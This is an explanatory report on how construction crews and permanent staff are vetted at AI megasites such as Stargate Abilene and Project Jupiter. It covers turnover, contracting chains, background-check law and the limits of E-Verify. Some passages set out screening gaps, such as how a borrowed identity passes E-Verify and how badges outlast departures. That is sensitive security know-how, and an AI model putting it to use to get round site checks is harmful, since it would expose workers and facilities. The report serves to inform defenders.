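# Background vetting of construction and operations workers at AI megasites

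## Who works on an AI megasite, and what could they reach?

An AI megasite is a data center campus for artificial intelligence that draws hundreds of megawatts of electricity or more and takes thousands of workers to build. It consists of a few very large halls full of computers, and the power plant, cooling equipment and network links that keep them running, on a plot that may exceed a thousand acres. Vetting is any process for deciding whether to trust a person with access to such a site. It ranges from a search of criminal records to a government investigation.

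Two groups need that access. Thousands of tradespeople build the campus, most of them employed by subcontractors, and many leave within months. A permanent staff of hundreds, or perhaps a thousand or more, runs it. The two groups work side by side for a long time because companies switch on the first halls well before they finish the last.

### Stargate Abilene, from bare ground to running servers

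OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is building Stargate, a $500 billion program of AI data centers, with the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. The first campus is in Abilene, in west Texas. The developer, Crusoe, began construction in June 2024 and had power in two buildings within a year. Oracle started bringing in racks of Nvidia servers in June 2025, and by September the campus was training and running models, according to Crusoe (2025). By then, a second phase was well under way that would add six buildings and bring the campus to a planned 1.2 gigawatts, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported.

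The construction crew in Abilene outgrew at least one early forecast. Crusoe counted just over 1,000 construction workers on site in January 2025, in a statement carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). As the second phase began, the daily number passed 3,000, and AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout* gave the expected peak as nearly 5,000. That September, an Oracle (2025) fact sheet marked as internal put the daily number at more than 6,400. When crews topped off the last of the eight buildings, Crusoe thanked the 7,000 tradespeople who came to the site daily, a figure that W.Media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* repeats.

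The trades on site change as construction proceeds. Heavy-equipment operators, truckers, gravel layers and paving crews come first, then the people who pour concrete and put up walls and roofs. After that, electricians and pipefitters do most of the work. Electrical subcontractors take 45% to 70% of a data center's construction budget, according to an International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers estimate in The Texas Tribune. Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, had about 1,800 craft workers there at its peak and drew its west Texas crews from 37 states, according to an interview with its president in *Crusoe Energy’s West Texas Data Center Projects Showcase Speed, Scale, and Collaboration* (Bernstein, 2026).

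Much of the public detail about who else is on site comes from reports of injuries. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), a TIME investigation, draws on federal safety filings, lawsuits and emergency call logs from Abilene. The people in these records include a man helping to guide an excavator, a worker under 1,400 pounds of glass panels, another insulating pipes from a ladder, and a driver delivering concrete. A second driver, Daniel Gonzalez, injured his head while dropping off a box of electrical components at the city's other Stargate site. He has since made several more deliveries there. Drivers like him are not part of a building crew, so a headcount of construction workers may well leave them out.

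At Building 7, one of the halls at Abilene, heavy construction was planned to overlap with the installation of delicate equipment. Two separate entries on the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) give the schedule. The first covers a $292 million shell, with a small guard house, and work running from June 2025 to December 2026. The second covers the $384 million fit-out of the office and data hall inside that shell, from June 2025 to June 2026. Companies file these dates in advance and often miss them.

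The same overlap exists across the whole campus. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that four of the eight buildings were operating while work continued on the rest, and its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projected completion in the third quarter. By August the date had slipped to 2027, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026). Bernstein describes a third phase, due in December 2027, that would bring the site to ten buildings. Microsoft has taken over the land next door, where Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026) still showed construction in July. Building crews have therefore worked near live AI servers at Abilene since the middle of 2025, and probably will for at least another year.

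### How many people pass through

A daily headcount is a poor guide to how many people an owner would have to vet, because that number also depends on churn, the rate at which workers and subcontractors join and leave a site.

Oracle's Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus under construction in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, provides unusually good evidence on worker turnover. Oracle had to file a jobs report with the county in return for its tax arrangements, and Searchlight New Mexico published the figures. The report listed 2,105 construction jobs through 30 June 2026 and 5,969 people who had worked on the project at some point. If the smaller number is the crew at the end of June, nearly two-thirds of those workers had left after about nine months of construction. Workers told a visiting state legislator that they went from job to job and might stay a couple of weeks. Another legislator reasonably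 warned against relying on such anecdotes, but the ratio in Oracle's report also suggests high turnover.

Workers have arrived just as quickly. In *Project Jupiter*, Oracle executive Pitcock (2026) said that more than 600 people joined in July, bringing the crew to more than 2,700. In September, Oracle told the county that construction jobs had risen by 34% since its last presentation in July (KRWG, *Oracle representatives update Doña Ana County Board of Commissioners on Project Jupiter*, 2026). That means roughly 2,800 to 3,600 people, depending on which July figure the company started from.

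The Jupiter record casts doubt on the best-known figure for Abilene. Chow gives Oracle's total for the first campus as some 8,000 people and 20 million hours of work, which averages 2,500 hours each, or close to ten months at the 60-hour weeks that one electrician there described. With 7,000 people on site every day, the total could be 8,000 only if hardly anyone left. The figure is probably a round number for the size of the workforce, not a count of everyone who ever held a badge. At Jupiter's ratio of people to jobs, a crew of 7,000 would imply nearly 20,000 individuals. That may be too many, since the first months of a project bring in a lot of short-stay specialists, but it is a more plausible rough figure than 8,000.

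Planners cannot rely on the announced peaks either. In September 2025, Oracle expected about 2,500 construction jobs at Jupiter. By March 2026, another post by the same executive, *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* (Pitcock, 2026), had raised that to about 4,000. At Hyperion, the campus Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, the company's *One Year In* (2025) forecast a peak of 5,000 workers by June 2026. The next month, Meta enlarged the project to 5 gigawatts of computing equipment, and the expected peak rose to 7,500, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*.

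### The chain of contracts

The company with the most to lose from a bad hire rarely does the hiring. At Abilene, OpenAI uses computers that Oracle owns. Crusoe develops the buildings and owns them through a joint venture, on a campus run by another firm, Lancium. An earlier plan also involved Microsoft. Oracle would have leased the site and passed it on to Microsoft, which would have made it available to OpenAI. Project Jupiter is also split among several companies. The trade directory Baxtel lists two developers, BorderPlex Digital Assets and STACK Infrastructure, with Oracle as tenant and operator on an 18-year lease and OpenAI as the main customer.

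The owner or developer usually signs with one general contractor, which runs the site and hires trade contractors for electrical, mechanical and other specialist work. Trade contractors pass parts of their jobs to smaller subcontractors, who may do the same again. At the bottom there may be a labour supplier, such as a staffing agency, that provides workers by the hour rather than finished work. Union hiring halls can play a similar role. Obando (2026) reports in *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* that about 700 union tradespeople will work under a project labor agreement at OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Michigan. Such an agreement sets common terms with the unions for a whole project, and under it the union hall commonly sends the workers.

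Crusoe flattened the top of this pyramid by signing directly with three prime contractors: DPR Construction for the building, Southland Industries for mechanical work and Rosendin for electrical work. Rosendin's president credits the arrangement with much of the project's speed. The lower tiers remained, and local subcontractors such as Abilene Glass & Mirror and Ruiz-Boyter Construction & Supplies appear in the accident files that Chow obtained. Meta has three general contractors at Hyperion (DPR, Turner and Mortenson, according to ConstructConnect). By the end of 2025, more than 160 Louisiana businesses were also supporting construction there, and Meta now uses a state website to find more.

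People often get these jobs through someone they know. Oracle's *The work came home* (2026) profiles Angel Velasquez, a pipefitter who runs a crew at Project Jupiter and has helped friends get work on the site. Searchlight New Mexico met a 20-year-old from Phoenix on his first day there, whose mother had been working on the project for a month for Clayco, a large construction firm. Hiring this way isn't suspicious, and a foreman's word that someone is reliable may be worth more than a database search. But it means OpenAI or Oracle will know very little about who is on site unless someone further down the contracting chain collects the information and passes it up.

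An owner's main tool for closing that gap is the flow-down clause, a contract term that requires each contractor to impose the owner's rules on its own subcontractors. A vetting rule reaches a worker insulating pipes only if every contract between him and the owner contains it and every firm in between carries it out. Owners pass safety rules down the same chain, and Chow found that responsibility for them weakens along the way.

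### The permanent staff

Estimates of how many people will run a finished campus have varied widely. For Abilene, one early figure was 57, and Crusoe's was more than 100. A later local account in Construction Owners put the number at about 300. Oracle promised nearly 1,700 in its 2025 fact sheet, which covered the campus and a planned expansion, but gave a figure of 1,000 in August 2026. OpenAI had dropped the expansion by then, which may explain some of the decrease. The remaining differences probably come from whom each company counts, since a developer that looks after the building may leave out the tenant's technicians.

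Project Jupiter has the same problem, but worse. Oracle publicly expects about 1,500 long-term jobs, though its agreement with the county requires only 775. Bowling (2026), in *Court filing appears to contradict Project Jupiter’s promised job figures*, found a court filing in which Oracle promised "at least 800".

| Campus | Building crew | Permanent jobs expected |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 7,000 a day near the peak (W.Media) | 1,000 (Hunt and colleagues) |
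| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | More than 2,700 in July 2026 (Pitcock) | "At least 800" (Bowling) to about 1,500 (Pitcock) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | 7,500 expected at peak (Louisiana Economic Development) | About 1,000 (Louisiana Economic Development) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 5,000 expected (Pitcock) | More than 1,600 (Oracle) |

On these numbers, the permanent staff is about a seventh the size of the peak construction crew at Abilene and Hyperion, and about a third at Shackelford County. The crew at Project Jupiter is still growing, but the permanent staff there would equal between a fifth and nearly two-fifths of the roughly 4,000 construction jobs Oracle expects. Technicians form the core of the permanent staff, who stay after most of the builders leave. According to Data Center Dynamics, when Oracle began recruiting for Abilene it advertised at least 35 technician posts, with more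 for the night shift, as well as posts for site leads, a commissioning engineer and a manager of physical security. Facilities engineers and electricians look after power and cooling, logistics staff receive shipments, and guards watch the site around the clock. Crusoe also expected to employ turbine operators, since Abilene has its own gas plant. Meta's list of jobs at Hyperion includes kitchen staff.

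Oracle's lists do not include cleaners or the engineers that makers of chillers, generators and servers send to maintain their products. Both groups commonly work for outside firms, so a running campus also has a contracting chain, though a shorter one.

### What there is to reach

The most valuable things on the campus are the weights of AI models. Weights are a model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which the developer adjusts by training the model on vast quantities of data until it performs well. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* says they "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Training can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, but anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can remove the developer's safeguards against misuse.

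Developers have sometimes kept model weights on researchers' own machines as well as in data centers. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centers published by the research organisation FAR.AI, expects developers to increasingly confine weights to data centers. That would close off other routes to the weights, so the security of the buildings and who can enter them would matter more.

Four kinds of harm are worth keeping apart, because they call for different access:

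- Theft means carrying something off, whether a copy of the weights, a piece of hardware or a reel of copper cable.
- Sabotage means damaging equipment or altering a system so that it fails or misbehaves. It does not require going near a server, since the computers stop when the power or cooling does.
- Espionage means learning secrets. The target may be a developer's know-how as well as its weights, and a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give some of that away, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out.
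- Planting a device means leaving something hidden on the site that will gather information or cause damage later.

The site has no servers or model weights while crews prepare the ground and put up the building's shell, and the everyday problem is ordinary theft of materials. But workers can also see the ground, the structure and at least some of the drawings. The drawings stay useful because they show where power, cooling and network lines will run for the life of the building. Workers whom Chow interviewed had signed non-disclosure agreements, which industry managers defend as a way to protect trade secrets. These agreements do little to deter a spy, though they give honest workers a reason to keep quiet.

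Fit-out probably exposes more than any other stage of construction. Electricians, pipefitters and cabling crews spend months inside the plant rooms, the network rooms and the spaces behind walls and under floors, all of which are open for the only time in the building's life. Crews are also at their largest, and the pressure to finish is greatest. Workers could sabotage equipment at this stage, but a planted device is harder to deal with because it could cause harm long after the person who planted it has left. That person might have left a year before the first server arrived. Some workers who matter never enter the campus. A Rosendin subsidiary assembled 60% of the electrical infrastructure for the company's west Texas projects in modules off site.

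Engineers then commission the site by testing power and cooling under load, and technicians install the racks. At this stage, builders, equipment makers and future operating staff all work in the same hall, around machines that will soon hold model weights. Far fewer people work in a finished hall, but each can reach far more valuable assets. Technicians routinely handle servers, a guard may be able to open almost any door, and a cleaner may be alone in a corridor at night.

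Reading the data on a server takes much more than physical access to it. Encryption and other technical defences are meant to stop technicians from reading that data, and good ones reduce the risk a technician poses even without vetting. They are not yet good enough to make vetting unnecessary. An essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, by the lead author of RAND's report on securing model weights, calls for new hardware protection against "insiders with legitimate physical access" (IFP). It also argues that no existing facility can make full use of frontier AI systems while defending them against the most capable states.

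### Access before job title

A job title is therefore a poor basis for deciding how closely to vet someone. An electrician wiring an empty shell can do limited damage, but the same person called back a year later to replace a breaker beside a running hall can do a great deal. Gonzalez, with his box of electrical components, was in the middle of a working site, while a senior executive may never go near one. It matters more which rooms a person can enter, what is in them at the time, and whether anyone is watching. Security staff use the term "unescorted access" for permission to enter a controlled area without an authorized companion, and much of the practical argument about vetting concerns who should have it.

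How much this matters depends on who might be behind an insider. The 2024 RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues) provides the usual yardstick, which is a set of five security levels defined by the strongest attacker a system can probably withstand. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs, SL2 covers professional but opportunistic attackers, and SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 is meant to withstand most routine operations by the leading state agencies. An SL5 system could plausibly stop those agencies even when they make attacking it a top priority. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes these attackers as having expertise years ahead of what is publicly known.

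The levels rate systems, but they also change what an owner needs to know about workers. A copper thief may well have a criminal record, but a state with years to prepare can choose someone who has none, or approach a worker who passed every check before starting. The Institute for Progress essay proposes restricting physical access at an SL5 facility to vetted individuals who are necessary for its operation. That rule is workable for a few hundred technicians and guards, but much harder to apply at a site like Abilene, where several thousand people were still building the next hall.

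## How are contractors' crews and temporary workers screened today?

Employers usually vet data center construction workers with a commercial background check, a records search they buy from a private screening firm. The firm searches court records and commercial databases but has no access to intelligence files. Many workers also take a drug test, though some job postings mention neither a background check nor a drug test.

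The clearest public evidence comes from job postings by Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which covers Washington and Northern Virginia. The postings include the employer's conditions. IBEW Local 26's *Metro Zone* (2025) has 14 postings for data center work starting in December 2025. Eight of them, covering 72 of the 96 openings, called for a background check. Three mentioned only a drug test, and three mentioned no check. A year earlier, in IBEW Local 26's *Inside Wireman* (2024), only two of six data center postings called for a background check.

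Screening seems to depend largely on the contractor or the contractor's customer. J.E. Richards asked for a background check in every posting on both lists. Dynalectric and Rosendin, the electrical contractor at Abilene, never mentioned one in their postings, but they may still run checks at orientation.

### What owners put in their contracts

If an electrician takes a job with a third-tier subcontractor, three firms stand between her employer and the owner: a general contractor, an electrical contractor and a smaller subcontractor. The owner's flow-down clause therefore has to appear in four contracts.

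Microsoft has published the most explicit rule. Suppliers must pass its code of conduct down to their subcontractors and get written approval for each subcontractor on each job, according to Microsoft's *Supplier Code of Conduct (SCoC) and training*. Anyone who needs to enter a building that Microsoft owns or leases must have a background check first, and a worker who refuses gets no badge. But under Microsoft's *External Suppliers Screening EMEA / Asia Frequently Asked Questions* (2022), which does not cover the United States, the supplier must decide whether subcontractors' staff need screening.

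Amazon requires vendors to screen anyone who will have an Amazon building badge, a login to its systems or an entry in its personnel database, as well as every independent contractor, according to First Advantage, the firm that handles the checks. An electrician on a bare site may not meet any of these criteria if the general contractor issues her badge. But Amazon does screen some electrical crews. In a posting for 20 electricians at Virginia data centers, IBEW Local 26 warned that the check for an Amazon Web Services badge could take two weeks, and its *Metro Zone* (2026) repeated the warning a month later.

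Oracle's rule matters most for Stargate, and it is looser. Oracle (2024) requires suppliers to run background checks on all personnel, but lets them decide how thorough to be, in proportion to the risk of each role. Suppliers must hold subcontractors to similar standards and keep a list of those subcontractors for Oracle. The company defines a "facility" as a place from which someone could reach its confidential information, systems or networks. An empty building shell arguably isn't one, although a contractor holding confidential drawings could still fall under the standard. The builders at Abilene work for Crusoe, not Oracle, so the standard binds them only if Crusoe's contracts, which are not public, repeat it.

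The other owners disclose less. Google's *Supplier Code of Conduct* applies to "sub-tier suppliers", but it covers working conditions, the environment and ethics. Google also screens its construction suppliers as companies, checking their finances, among other things, according to Achilles, which sells it the service. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have published a rule on background checks for individual construction workers. One reason may be the industry's secrecy. IBEW's *A 21st Century Goldrush* reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and Alphabet require contractors and union locals to sign non-disclosure agreements.

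### From job offer to site badge

No owner has published the full sequence for a construction site, but Amazon's screening firm, First Advantage, has documented enough to follow much of it. Its *XtdForce Amazon Contingent Workforce (ACW) User Guide for Vendors* (2023) describes the process from the employer's side. The electrician's employer first registers with First Advantage, which confirms that the business is real, sometimes by inspecting its premises through a mobile app. The employer then orders a check and usually pays for it by credit card. The electrician gets an email, fills in her details on a phone or computer, and signs a consent form with a finger. She has ten days to do this, and the search starts only when she has finished.

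Amazon sets the criteria for passing but does not show them to vendors. When a result is unclear, First Advantage marks it "decisional", and the vendor reads the full report and decides without knowing how Amazon would judge the case. The vendor may also need the worker within days, which gives it a reason to approve them. Once the system lists the worker as compliant, the vendor can send its contact at Amazon a screenshot.

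Microsoft's suppliers use a different screening firm, HireRight. In the United States, HireRight confirms directly to Microsoft that a check meets its standard, which is better evidence than a screenshot. Under the rules for Europe and Asia, the supplier still decides what to do about a worker whose record doesn't meet the standard.

| | Amazon (First Advantage) | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
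| Who orders the check | Vendor | Supplier | Supplier |
| Who pays | Vendor | Supplier, or the worker if the supplier has no account | Not stated |
| Who judges an unclear result | Vendor | Supplier (Europe and Asia rules) | Supplier |
| When a worker needs a new check | After leaving the vendor, or after 90 days without Amazon work | After changing employer or a break in the work (Europe and Asia rules) | Not stated |

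Someone has to check that the electrician matches her documents, and the contractor J.E. Richards does this at orientation, to which new hires must bring current papers. Those papers usually also establish her work authorization, the legal right to be employed, but not whether she is trustworthy. For a job at a site called QTS DH5, the contractor also wanted US citizens with two forms of identification. Orientation may be the only time before the electrician collects a badge that anyone compares her face with her papers, and the person doing it works for her employer.

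The drug test is ordered separately. Amazon expects one for anyone who works with heavy equipment or in high-voltage areas, so an electrician would normally need it. Some Local 26 postings are open only to people on a "drug tested list", which saves time. The test is mainly a safety measure that may keep an impaired worker away from a live switchboard, and it does not assess loyalty.

Safety induction comes next, and on two of the J.E. Richards jobs it took two days. At VUMC, a medical center in Nashville, construction workers watch a safety video, pass a quiz, bring a printed drug test result and hand in a registration form signed by a sponsor. They then get an appointment to pick up a photo badge.

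J.E. Richards treats all hiring as temporary until the criminal check and orientation are complete. Its postings don't make clear whether a new electrician can work on site in the meantime.

At the gate, a card reader checks the badge against a list. Sitemetric's *Data Center Construction*, a sales page, describes a system that links each badge to a worker's credentials, logs every entry and raises an alert when someone strays into a restricted area. The company advertises more than 16,000 registered workers and 4,000 on site daily. It does not give the number of data center projects that use such a system, or the number that rely only on a card and a guard.

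Controls are much tighter at a finished building. Microsoft requires a biometric check to go beyond the entrance and a metal detector screening on the way in and out of the data center floor. Access lasts only for an approved period. Visitors must stay with an escort, and unreturned visitor badges expire within 24 hours.

### What the records search covers

HireRight's *Preferred Provider Background Screening Program* lists the checks in Microsoft's US screening package. A Social Security number trace finds names and addresses linked to the worker's number. The screening firm needs the addresses to know which courts to search, because most American criminal cases are in state and county courts. HireRight also looks for felonies and misdemeanors, federal cases and international sanctions, and searches a national criminal database. The criminal searches go back up to seven years.

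Private companies compile national databases of this kind from records that courts, prisons and sex-offender registries release in bulk. The databases are incomplete because some counties release very little. A careful screening firm checks any match with the court before relying on it.

Commercial firms match people to records mainly by name and date of birth. This method can attribute a stranger's conviction to someone with a common name, or miss a conviction under a name the worker did not disclose. Fingerprints are far more reliable, but private employers generally cannot search the FBI's fingerprint files unless a law gives their industry access. Microsoft describes a fingerprint check only in connection with cloud services for the US government, even for its own employees.

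Contractors' workers are checked less thoroughly than permanent staff. Microsoft confirms the education and five-year employment history of the people it hires directly, but its standard supplier check includes neither. That check would probably not reveal whether a contractor's electrician had spent the past three years abroad, or who had employed them. It also would not normally reveal sealed convictions, debts, or contact with a foreign intelligence service.

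*Resources for Onboarding and Employment Screening* (2024), a fact sheet from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), suggests that employers in critical infrastructure consider references, credit checks and professional licenses as well as criminal records. It also advises them to screen temporary contractors and vendors. Owners are not required to follow this advice.

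### What the law allows

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 remains the main federal law on these checks and applies whenever an employer buys a report from a screening firm. The employer must tell the worker about the check in a separate document and get her written permission. Before rejecting her because of the report, it must send her a copy and a summary of her rights so she can dispute mistakes. First Advantage mails these letters to the address the worker gave, which may not help an electrician staying near a site two states from home.

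Screening firms must also follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took the position that matching records by name alone breaks this rule. The bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the rule remains in force.

The act limits how long firms can report some negative information. They generally cannot report an arrest that is more than seven years old and did not lead to a conviction, but they can report convictions indefinitely unless a state sets its own limit. The federal time limit does not apply to jobs expected to pay $75,000 a year or more, which would include many electricians working 60-hour weeks, so an owner could look back further than seven years in many cases.

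A wilful violation of background-check law can cost an employer $100 to $1,000 per person, and possibly punitive damages, according to SHRM, the human resources association. On a large site, a wilful violation involving a defective consent form given to 7,000 workers would cost $700,000 to $7 million before any punitive damages.

Fair-chance laws, many of which are called "ban the box" laws after the box on application forms that asks about convictions, add rules that depend on where the site is. New Mexico, the home of Project Jupiter, forbids private employers to ask about criminal history on a first application. Louisiana, where Meta is building Hyperion, forbids employers to consider arrests that did not lead to a conviction and requires them to assess convictions individually. Texas has no statewide law of this kind for private employers. A federal law passed in 2019 also forbids contractors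 to ask about criminal history before a conditional offer for jobs that are part of a federal contract, with exceptions that include work requiring access to classified information.

Federal guidance on employers' use of criminal records has lost much of its force. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, advised employers to weigh the seriousness of an offence, how long ago it happened and the nature of the job. It was concerned that a blanket ban on people with records could exclude some racial groups at a higher rate. In 2025, after an executive order against claims based on such unequal effects, the EEOC told its staff to close cases based only on those effects. Workers can still sue over such effects themselves.

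None of these laws prevents an owner from checking everyone who enters a site, but they make it slower to reject someone properly. At Project Jupiter, where workers spoke of staying a couple of weeks, a dispute over a background report could easily last longer than the job.

### What churn does to the process

A check may take two weeks, so a foreman who loses two electricians on Friday and wants replacements on Monday has reason to use whatever flexibility the rules allow. Amazon, for example, waives the new check for workers who start within five business days of their employer's registration with First Advantage, if First Advantage or another screening firm has already checked them. This is a sensible way to avoid delay, but it relies on an older check that may have used different standards.

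Other rules make honest workers repeat checks for little benefit. Under Microsoft's rules for Europe and Asia, a worker who changes suppliers needs a new check even if she still works for Microsoft. The new employer pays for a search of much the same records and learns nothing about her conduct on the last job. Nuclear plants share that kind of information, but data center owners have not disclosed any equivalent.

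Sharing what is known about workers could work well, because many of the same people turn up repeatedly. In IBEW's *The DATA CENTER Surge*, a union representative describes money "moving that same group of people around the country". The article also shows why personal knowledge is becoming less reliable. The IBEW local near Hyperion has 500 members, nearly all of whom already had work, and it may need to find 1,000 or 2,000 electricians for Meta. A union official may know the 500 members well but can't know most of the newcomers.

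Hiring through agencies adds more employers to the chain. MacDillions Global Energy advertised for 12 technicians to do six months of data center work in Nevada. The advertisement's title also named another firm, Direct Line Global, as well as Amazon Web Services and Google. Applicants could take $27 an hour as employees or $30 through their own companies. MacDillions asked for a full background check, a drug test and employment verification, so agency workers may be checked more thoroughly than a union electrician. But there could be two or three other companies between Google or Amazon and the person handling the cables, including that worker's own one-person company.

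Some owners' policies increase the turnover. Google's temporary data center workers had to wait at least six months before they could apply for another position, according to *Underpaid and overworked*, a Data Center Dynamics article. When such workers leave, supervisors who have watched them for months get replacements they know only from a background report.

That report covers only events before the check, and the usual process does not update it. Microsoft's Europe and Asia rules generally require no new check until the worker's current assignment ends. Neither those rules nor Oracle's supplier standard requires a worker to report an arrest in the meantime. An individual contract might. If it doesn't, an electrician arrested on a Saturday could be back at work on Monday without the owner knowing.

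Departures create a similar problem. Oracle's *Supplier Co-Location Security Standard* (2024) requires operators of the leased data centers it covers to remove a departing employee's access within 24 hours. Microsoft cancels badges immediately when someone leaves and reviews its access lists every quarter. These rules work well for staff whose departure appears in the company's own records. But when a third-tier subcontractor lets someone go, several firms must pass on the news before anyone at the gate can act. If one of them doesn't, the badge may keep working until the next review.

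A working badge can also admit someone other than the worker it was issued to, because a card reader can't check who is holding it. A biometric reader or a guard who compares the photo can catch the mismatch. Site owners don't publish figures on how often construction workers lend their badges or how often former workers use theirs.

### Labour brokers and false identities

A flow-down clause works only if the companies in the chain disclose their involvement, and labour brokers, who supply crews to subcontractors, often do not. The New Republic's *The Construction Industry’s Invisible Villains* describes a billion-dollar film studio project in New York where about a dozen workers wore Gotham Drywall shirts. When a carpenters' union officer asked who employed them, they gave several different answers. One man's employer had closed and reopened under a new name.

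On another New York job, union representatives counted 15 workers in Gotham Drywall uniforms, but company papers they recovered from the trash listed only eight. Background checks on those eight would have missed nearly half the crew. The union also visited the addresses of 18 shell companies that had worked with the firm and found only private homes and apartments. On some sites, The New Republic reports, a WhatsApp thread is the only record of who came to work.

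The unions have an interest in exposing non-union rivals, and Gotham Drywall did not respond to the magazine. None of these cases involved a data center. The largest AI megasites are probably less exposed, since big contractors run them and union members do much of the electrical work. A proper gate system would also force a broker to name every worker. The risk is greater in trades that pay less and are less unionized, such as drywall and cleaning.

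Written assurances from subcontractors further down the chain may be worth very little. The New Republic describes a Florida shell company that claimed a payroll of $43,200 for four workers. In one year, it cashed more than $11 million in checks and obtained 450 insurance certificates, which contractors rely on as proof that a subcontractor is insured. A subcontractor willing to do that could just as easily sign a false statement that it had vetted its crew.

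Brokers can also have considerable control over the workers they supply. Workers told The New Republic about unpaid wages, debts to smugglers and threats, and one said a broker had offered him cocaine to sell in place of his pay. A criminal or foreign agent who wanted something done on a site could exploit this control over a worker who has no criminal record and no wish to do harm.

Identity checks can fail badly enough that children are hired. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Expansion Poses High Risk of Child Labor Issues* (2026), two lawyers argue that data center construction combines several known risk factors for child labour, including night shifts, hazardous work and heavy use of subcontractors and labour brokers. Their evidence comes from industries such as food processing, where investigators in 2023 found children as young as 13 working overnight. They do not cite a case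 from a data center.

The best-known of those cases involved Packers Sanitation Services, a contractor that cleaned slaughterhouses. In February 2023 the US Department of Labor announced that the company had employed at least 102 children in dangerous jobs at 13 plants. The company said it used E-Verify, the government's system for confirming work authorization, and suggested that some applicants might have used false identities. E-Verify can confirm that a name and number belong to an adult who may legally work, even when a child has presented them. A Social Security number trace has the same weakness, because it can lead an employer to the clean record of a real person other than the applicant.

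## What changes when workers are migrants or foreign nationals?

An employer needs to find out three separate things about a new worker: whether she is who she says she is, whether she may work in the country, and whether she can be trusted near the equipment. Passing one check doesn't mean passing the others, though people often assume it does. An electrician with a valid work permit may be helping a foreign intelligence service, and lacking a permit doesn't make a roofer dishonest. When workers come from abroad, their identity is harder to confirm, their permission to work can lapse, and most of the records that bear on trust are in another country.

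### What the I-9 and E-Verify establish

US employers must complete a Form I-9 for each person they hire. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the worker fills in the first part when she is hired and signs it under penalty of perjury. Within three business days, someone acting for the employer examines her documents and signs the form too. If the job will last less than three business days, the employer must do this when she is hired.

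The worker can choose to prove both her identity and her permission to work with one document, such as a US passport or a green card (the permanent resident card), or with two, such as a driver's license and an unrestricted Social Security card. The employer must make sure that the documents appear genuine and relate to her, but does not have to contact the offices that issued them.

The direct employer must complete the I-9, so an owner like Oracle has none for a third-tier subcontractor's crew. A client does not complete one for an independent contractor either, such as a driver who owns his truck, but it must not knowingly use the labour of someone who lacks permission to work. A union electrician who moves between two firms in the same employers' association, under the same labour agreement, may not need a new form.

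With E-Verify, the employer also enters the worker's name, date of birth, Social Security number and other details from the I-9 into a system that compares them with federal records. In the first half of fiscal year 2025, the system confirmed 97.8% of 21.3 million cases almost instantly, according to Jenks's testimony to a House committee. A worker whose details don't match has eight working days to contest the result, and the employer must let her keep working in the meantime.

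Only 14% of employers had enrolled in E-Verify by June 2025, according to the Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification*. Ten states require all or most employers to use it, but Texas legislators have repeatedly failed to pass such a rule. A subcontractor at Abilene may therefore never run an E-Verify check unless a contract requires it.

Workers can also lose their permission to work without any change in their conduct, so the loss does not mean they have become more dangerous. The Trump administration has ended several programs that gave people temporary permission, and the Migration Policy Institute describes employers who no longer know which of their staff may stay.

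### How a borrowed identity gets through

An adult can get past E-Verify with someone else's details, as the children at Packers Sanitation may have done. Suppose a man buys a citizen's name, date of birth and Social Security number, and a forged driver's license with his own photograph. The supervisor at orientation sees that his face matches the license. E-Verify confirms that the name, date of birth and Social Security number match those of someone authorized to work. It may also compare the license number with state records, but it doesn't show the supervisor the state's photograph.

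According to E-Verify's *Photo Matching*, the system brings up an official photograph only for green cards, work permits, US passports and passport cards. E-Verify reports that more than 80% of employees instead prove their identity with a driver's license or state identification card. The photo check also depends on employers comparing the photographs carefully, but the DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021) found that the government had no way to monitor whether they did so properly. In fiscal year 2019, the system approved about 280,000 non-citizens without any photo check.

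*Unintended consequence*, Shimkus's article in the Flatwater Free Press, reports that immigration officers raided Glenn Valley Foods, a Nebraska meat company, in June 2025 and alleged that roughly 70 workers had used stolen identities. The company said it had run all its employees through E-Verify. The article also cites a 2009 evaluation which estimated that E-Verify cleared about half of the unauthorized workers whose details employers submitted. That estimate is too old to serve as a current failure rate, but E-Verify's main weakness remains that it can clear workers who use stolen identities.

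The labour supplier may be the source of false papers. Several workers told the Fort Worth Star-Telegram that a Texas staffing agency had given them stolen identities for jobs at a plant. The agency's owner denied this and said the workers had brought legitimate documents, which the agency vetted through E-Verify.

When a worker uses a borrowed name, the background check covers the wrong person. Taking fingerprints at the badge office would not reveal his real name, but it would stop him from returning under another one. Most people who borrow an identity probably just want the wages. A foreign intelligence service may not need a borrowed identity, since it can recruit someone whose papers are genuine.

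### What an employer may not ask

Federal law forbids an owner from insisting that everyone show a passport. Employers may not demand particular documents for the I-9, or ask for extra ones, because of a worker's citizenship, immigration status or national origin, according to the Justice Department's *Types Of Discrimination*. They also may not use E-Verify to screen applicants before a job offer.

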